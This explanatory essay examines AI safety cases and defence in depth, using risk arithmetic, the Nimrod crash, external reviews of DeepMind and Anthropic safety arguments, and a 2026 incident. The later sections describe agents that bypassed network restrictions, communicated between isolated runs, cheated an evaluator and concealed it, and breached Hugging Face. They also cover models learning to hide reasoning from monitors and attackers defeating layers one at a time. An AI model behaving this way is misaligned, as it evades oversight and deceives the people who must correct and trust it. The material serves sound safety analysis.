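In established practice, analysts start with the risk that society will tolerate, calculate how much a safety system must reduce the existing risk, and express the result as one of four Safety Integrity Levels. The lowest level requires the system to cut the risk by a factor of at least 10, and the highest by a factor of at least 10,000. In the hospital case, a tolerance of £20 million requires a factor of 5, which is below the lowest level. A tolerance of £1 million requires a factor of 100, which is where the second level begins. The developer cannot know how good its evidence has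 to be until someone chooses between the two tolerances.

Not every safety case depends on a single number. Britain's ALARP rule leaves room for judgement, but the regulator still publishes an upper limit.

#### Substitutes for a limit

One substitute is to claim that a model is no more dangerous than those already available. The evidence is fairly easy to collect, because testers can give the new model and existing ones the same tasks. But this claim is a form of the marginal risk standard, so it has the same problem of a rising baseline.

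A safety case can also claim that the model is below a capability threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case, dividing the top claim into a set of red lines for dangerous capabilities and giving evidence that the model crosses none of them. The paper offers the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that it would be sound even for near-term systems. To complete it, a developer would have to add the sub-claim that a model just below the red lines poses an acceptable risk, which no test can show without a stated risk tolerance.

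Both substitutes give reviewers something definite to check, unlike an undefined word such as "safe", but the developer still chooses the comparison or the threshold.

### The reports' account from 2024 to 2026

In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that developers of aviation technology, medical devices and defence software must show that their products do not exceed the regulator's maximum risk thresholds. He thought this approach would work for AI whether it progressed slowly or quickly. Less capable models often pose less risk, so the work of making a safety case would grow only as models became more capable.

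He also named two limits of safety cases. A safety case draws on the developer's expertise, but a regulator or another outsider needs enough expertise to judge it. Safety cases also often leave out important threats.

The 2025 edition repeated most of this and added that reviewers need resources as well as expertise. It also gave an example of an inability argument, in which a model could not cause unacceptable harm even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power.

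The 2026 edition reduces the subject to a short table entry, which defines a safety case and notes that researchers have explored the idea for AI and that some developers' frameworks mention it. The entry leaves out the burden of proof, the regulator's threshold and both limits. This shorter account fits how developers use the term, since they have no regulator's threshold to meet. But someone who read only this edition would not learn that the method normally depends on a threshold set by someone other than the developer.

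#### Risk cases

The interim and 2025 editions suggest a remedy from *Safety Cases* for omitted threats. A red team of outside experts writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and the reviewer reads it alongside the developer's safety case.

A risk case can refute a single sub-claim rather than the whole safety case. In the hospital example, the outside experts could show that the model is very good at negotiating ransoms, which would disprove the sub-claim that the developer's red team had found every important way the model could help attackers. This would also help the regulator, because judging a specific objection is easier than thinking of one. But a risk case cannot supply a missing limit. If the experts showed that the model would lead to two extra attacks a year, the reviewer would still need to know whether two is too many.

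### The Nimrod and other evidence from industry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

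Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, and the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision. They argue that work on a safety case should start with the design and continue until the system is retired. In their example, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. They find that most safety cases proposed for AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The Nimrod is an example of the danger, since BAE wrote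 the aircraft's safety case decades after the design was complete.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Feakins and colleagues therefore question the remedy in the International AI Safety Report. Their objection is a good reason not to present the remedy as established practice, but it does not show that a second document by hostile experts would be useless. In the Nimrod case, an expert trying to prove that the aircraft was dangerous would at least have had a reason to read BAE's reports.

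It is harder to show that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations under regulations first made in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators and regulators changed much else after the disaster, so a fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases contributed. The Nimrod accident shows that having a safety case is not enough, but it is a single failure and cannot show how often good safety cases prevent accidents.

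### What developers have tried with AI

#### Templates

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks in CAE notation. A developer can fill in its own model's results, much as in the hospital example. Feakins and colleagues object that one claim, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument is where a developer would have to explain why the tests resemble real attacks, which is the point a reviewer would most want to question.

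#### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scheming model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that such a model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of highly skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini did not meet these conditions.

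*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and for stating its reasoning unusually clearly, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than those DeepMind meant it to meet.

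The missing limit was a problem from the start because the safety case did not define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society does so, the developer has to state what scale of harm it means. To continue their review, they defined it themselves as more than $1 billion of losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

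They also found a counterexample to the claim about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Access to a system that distributes updates was enough to cause this without any concealment, so a scheming model with similar access might not need much stealth either. Their other counterexample is weaker. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, but this is less than half the loss they count as severe.

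The reviewers rated the test results as moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on this kind of test and weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could. Barrett and colleagues also wrote three "counter-cases", which are similar to the risk cases Bengio described. They argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests of behaviour, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation running it. The exercise suggests that outsiders can find important gaps from public documents alone. However, a company in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait three months for a first round of comments.

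#### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes similar arguments in what it calls risk reports. In the first, a 2025 pilot, it concluded that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft. Anthropic published a broader report in February 2026, the first under its rewritten safety policy.

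The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), most clearly resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and its tests of them. Another claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so a reviewer can directly challenge whether the report omits any threats. The sub-claim about earlier models resembles the reasoning that failed with the Nimrod, although Anthropic does not rely on it alone.

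*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological misuse filters for eleven months, which undermined an earlier rating. Even a logical argument can fail if a safeguard it relies on is not working.

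#### What METR found

Outside reviews have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticised how it reached them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

METR was more critical of the February report's claim that the same model posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other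 evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field after its release. Evidence from after a release can help a reviewer, but it can't justify the decision to release a model because the developer doesn't have it when making that decision.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report, whereas an oil company cannot revise its regulator's limits between safety cases.

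#### How independent the reviewers are

These reviews partly answer Bengio's concern about expertise, since METR specialises in testing advanced models. But the reviewers depended on Anthropic for information and for permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

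Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess. These are sensible protections against a repeat of the Nimrod safety case, in which the independent adviser approved work it had not read.

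Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verifying safety cases may be premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards such claims, but many use terms such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer can check whether a rating of "low" follows from the evidence, but no regulator has decided whether that level of risk is acceptable, so Anthropic makes that decision itself.

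## Defence in depth

When a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm. No single safeguard for general-purpose AI is reliable enough for this, so developers combine several. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth, which means using independent layers of protection so that if one fails, others still work.

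### From reactors to Swiss cheese

The term comes from military planning, and nuclear engineers adopted it early. A reactor's fuel sits in sealed metal tubes inside a steel vessel, and in most designs a containment building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material has to get past all three to reach the public. Fire protection rules for nuclear plants follow the same principle. Operators must try to prevent fires, detect and put out those that start, and be able to shut the reactor down safely if a fire keeps burning.

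The best-known illustration of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Each defence is a slice with holes of different sizes in different places, and an accident happens only when a hole in every slice lines up. Some holes are mistakes people make at the time, while others come from much earlier decisions by designers or managers and can go unnoticed for years. An example is the gap in Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological misuse, which the company overlooked for eleven months.

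The 2025 International AI Safety Report described defence in depth as common in nuclear safety and infectious disease control, and the 2026 edition includes a diagram of the Swiss cheese model. Both editions use the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these always works, but together they prevent many infections. They combine well because they work in different ways, so a badly fitting mask doesn't make a vaccine less effective. But someone who distrusts medical advice may skip all three and get no protection from any of them.

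### The layers in the reports

In the Second Key Update, Bengio divided the defences into four layers.

| Layer | Examples | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removing dangerous material from the training data; training the model to refuse harmful requests | The developer |
| Deployment | Filters on requests and answers; asking a person to confirm an AI agent's plan before it acts | The developer, or a company that builds the model into a product |
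| Monitoring after deployment | Marks that identify AI-generated content; tools that trace which model was involved in an incident | Developers, online platforms and investigators |
| Societal resilience | Backups kept off a hospital's network; checks on orders for biological materials | Hospitals, suppliers and governments |

The last layer includes controls that don't depend on the model. An amateur with instructions for a biological weapon would still need the materials to make one. A supplier that checks who is ordering them and refuses suspicious orders can stop the attack even if every safeguard on the model has failed. The check works just as well if the instructions came from a careless developer's model or from a book.

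Hospital ransomware has no similar bottleneck, because the attacker needs little more than a computer. Most of the defences are the hospital's own, such as prompt software updates and good backups, and thousands of hospitals must each maintain them.

AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions, need further controls. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Another is that people must be able to interrupt an agent.

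### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose three layers protect the model in the hospital case, and each lets through 20% of attempts to misuse it. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several layers at once. Suppose a single method defeats all three layers in 5% of attempts, and the layers fail independently in the other 95%. The overall probability that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or 5.76%, about seven times the 0.8% for fully independent layers.

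Without safeguards, the model adds an estimated £100 million of harm a year. If harm falls in proportion to the attempts stopped, £0.8 million a year remains with independent layers and £5.76 million with layers that have the shared weakness. A decision-maker who tolerates £1 million of harm a year would release the model only if the layers were independent, while one who tolerates £20 million would release it in either case.

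Adding more layers with the same weakness reduces the total only slightly. A fourth such layer would reduce it from 5.76% to 5.15%, because it would not stop the 5% of attempts that exploit the weakness. A fourth layer that also let through 20% but lacked the weakness would reduce the total to 1.15%, which would still leave £1.15 million of harm. With three layers, the residual harm would fall to £1 million only if the shared method worked in no more than about 0.2% of attempts.

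Testing each layer separately would hide the shared weakness. A tester would find that each layer lets through 24% of attempts (the shared 5%, plus 20% of the rest). Multiplying the three rates gives 1.4%, about a quarter of the true figure. The developer has to test the layers together to detect the weakness. In 1,000 attempts on the whole system, about 58 would succeed, compared with about 14 if the layers were independent.

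### Why AI layers share weaknesses

The two emergency generators in the earlier reactor example shared a fuel tank, so bad fuel could stop both. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled emergency generators at several reactors. Engineers can reduce such risks by using separate tanks and putting generators on higher ground, but the shared parts of AI safeguards are harder to see.

A filter that screens a model's answers is often an AI model itself. If the developer trains both models on similar text and similar examples of harmful requests, both are likely to misjudge the same requests. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. A filter trained on the same data would probably be weak in the same languages. Buying the filter from another company may help less than expected,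 because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

Improving one layer can also damage another. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of harmful plans. But Bengio warns that if developers use the monitor's findings to correct the model, the model may learn to hide the suspicious reasoning and still produce the harmful output. The monitor would then flag fewer problems, which developers could easily mistake for success.

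Human reviewers are not fully independent either. People tend to trust automated systems more than they should, so a reviewer who sees that a filter has passed a request may pass it too. Reviewers would be a more independent layer of defence if they were asked to decide before seeing the filter's result.

Stealing a model bypasses several layers of defence at once. Request filters, user vetting and account monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. Only the model's training and society's own defences remain, and the thief can undo some of the training. Developers who release a model's weights openly give up the same layers deliberately. Some evidence suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data protects open-weight models better than trying to suppress the knowledge after training.

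It is safest to assume that layers built by one company with one technology can fail for some of the same reasons. A supplier's check on an order or a hospital's offline backup has much less in common with a language model, which is a good reason to value these controls even when each one is weak.

### What the measurements cover

The reports' main figure on the strength of safeguards comes from the Second Key Update, which found that attackers who get ten tries can bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. The figure is based on results that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It gives the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts shortly after each model's release. The success rate had been falling, but slowly.

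If tries are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries means a chance of about 6.7% per try (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Safeguards that stop about 93% of individual tries would therefore stop only about half of the people who try ten times.

Persistence matters just as much in the hospital case. Three independent layers let through 0.8% of single attempts, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 7.7% of the time. If all attackers were this persistent, the residual harm would rise from £0.8 million to £7.7 million a year. With the shared weakness, about 45% of them would succeed, and the residual harm of £45 million a year would exceed even the £20 million tolerance.

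Monitoring can help by limiting how many times each attacker can try. If the developer suspended attackers after three failures, about 2.4% of them would get through independent layers. This would work only if suspended users could not easily open new accounts, so it also depends on user vetting.

The finding on ten attempts covers attacks on individual models and leaves out society's defences, so it doesn't show how well a complete set of layers works. The developers also reported the results themselves. The crowd-sourced study that Bengio cites for these rates collected over 60,000 successful attacks, which shows that safeguards have many weaknesses but not how often an attack gets past every layer.

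Bengio also cites research in which several layers combined were still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks designed to break each one. The multiplication above underestimates the risk from such attacks. An attacker who has to get past three layers by luck needs 125 tries on average (1 ÷ 0.008), while one who can work on each layer separately needs about five tries per layer, or 15 in total. Defenders can make it harder to attack the layers separately by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

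By early 2026, developers were increasingly combining safety-trained models with filters on requests and answers, and with other monitors. But Bengio still considered the overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain, partly because researchers have few shared ways to measure it. Developers' reports would be more useful if they compared how often attacks get past each layer alone with how often they get past all the layers together.

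### The agent incident of summer 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past several safeguards without a person directing the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

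Hugging Face's own layer of defence detected and contained the attack on the company, which took place between 11 and 13 July, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI did not find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

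OpenAI had monitoring, but it was too slow. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* explains how this can happen. A monitor may be able to detect a problem in one agent's record, but raising an alert across millions of records is a different task. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless records, a million records produce about 1,000 false alarms, and staff may overlook the real one.

The number of agents also weakened the layers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). If a set of safeguards fails against one agent in 1,000, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents gets through. If agents can communicate, that agent can tell the others how it got through, making a rare failure common.

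#### What the panel concluded

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Safeguards designed today may not work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

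Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said that layered safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity are a starting point but may not be enough for more capable agents. She called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The brief reviews options from other industries without recommending any. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes are in random places and an accident passes through them by chance. The model doesn't fit an agent that can plan and understands its safeguards, because such an agent can search for the holes, as a human attacker does. The layers may still be useful, but nobody can calculate their combined strength by multiplying their failure rates.

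This one incident does not justify the word "unravelling", however. If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the incident provides little evidence about the performance of well-maintained layers, and Hugging Face's defences did stop the attack on its systems. The panel has better support for its claim that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the panel's brief for endorsing defence in depth but then focusing mainly on alignment and technical controls. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the company's oversight and security failed. They want legal liability to play a larger role.

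Their argument fits the layered approach better than their criticism of the brief might suggest. Decisions about deadlines, staffing and security budgets affect every layer a company runs, so poor management is a common cause of failure across them. Liability for damage would give managers a reason to maintain them all. But liability usually applies after an accident, and it does not give engineers a way to contain an agent that looks for ways to escape. The panel also notes difficult questions about applying liability to AI, such as what counts as reasonable care and what to do about losses too large for one company to cover.

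### Why layers do less for systemic risks

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues caution that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less to address systemic risks. The reports use "systemic risks" to mean society-wide risks, such as labour market disruption, rather than the severe model risks the term refers to in EU law.

Suppose an insurance company uses a general-purpose model to process claims and cuts 400 of its 1,000 jobs. None of the three technical layers prevents any of this harm. Training has no effect because processing claims is a legitimate task that the model should not refuse. The filters have no reason to block ordinary insurance documents, and monitoring shows only a customer using the product as the developer intended.

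Only society's layer remains. If unemployment benefits replace 60% of lost pay for six months, and a typical worker takes a year to find a similar job, the benefits cover 30% of the year's losses. The other 70% gets past all four layers, compared with 0.8% of the attackers in the hospital case. Retraining might shorten the time out of work, but if many employers cut similar jobs at once, there will be fewer jobs to retrain for.

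Better safeguards could even make the disruption larger, because an insurer is more likely to replace its staff with a model that rarely makes mistakes and is hard to misuse than with an unreliable one. The harm also comes from many decisions by different employers, each of which may be lawful and profitable, so there is no single failure to prevent. Customers may benefit from lower prices, so people will disagree about how much of the change is harmful.

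The size of the effect is uncertain too. The UN panel's preliminary report found it unclear whether productivity gains from AI would affect jobs, as the journalist Le Poidevin reported in July 2026. Governments cannot easily decide how much income support to prepare without knowing how many people will need it.

Developers could still help by releasing a model gradually, which would give workers and governments more time to adjust. Data on how companies use the model could also provide early warning of which jobs are changing. These measures help society respond, but they do not block the harm the way a filter blocks a request.

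Layers are more useful against another systemic risk in the 2026 edition, which is that many sectors depend on a small number of models, so one fault could affect all of them. A hospital that keeps paper procedures can continue working if its AI system fails. Switching to a second AI supplier may not help if both suppliers use the same underlying model.

### How many layers are enough

Defence in depth can appear to make risk tolerance unnecessary, because if every safeguard is imperfect and more layers always reduce the risk, a developer could keep adding layers without deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

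But every layer has a cost. Filters need computing power, and they also block legitimate users. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and the errors are independent, five filters block nearly 5%. In the hospital case, some of those requests would come from security staff trying to repair their systems. A developer therefore has to stop adding layers at some point, and the right point depends on the tolerance. With independent layers that each let through 20%, the numbers needed are:

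| Estimated added harm a year, without safeguards | Layers needed to meet a £20 million tolerance | Layers needed to meet a £1 million tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| £6.25 million | 0 | 2 |
| £100 million | 1 | 3 |
| £1.6 billion | 3 | 5 |

A developer with three layers could truthfully claim to practise defence in depth in every row. It would meet the £1 million tolerance in the first two rows but not in the last, where the layers would leave £12.8 million of harm a year.

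Cost-benefit analysis offers another stopping rule, which appears not to need a risk tolerance. In the £100 million case, the first layer prevents £80 million of harm a year, the second £16 million, the third £3.2 million and the fourth £0.64 million. If each layer costs £2 million a year, the developer should stop after three.

But the result depends on the price of each layer. If each cost £20 million a year, the same rule would stop after one and leave £20 million of harm. Most of that harm would fall on hospitals and patients, while the developer saved the money. Britain's ALARP rule would probably require the second layer as well, but ALARP also sets an upper limit on risk. Without one, a cost-benefit rule can determine which layers are worth buying, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

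A tolerance would also determine how much evidence a developer needs that its layers fail independently. With three layers and a tolerance of £20 million, the developer could release the model in the £100 million case even if one method defeated every layer in 19% of attempts. With a tolerance of £1 million, it would have to show that no method did so in more than about 0.2% of attempts.
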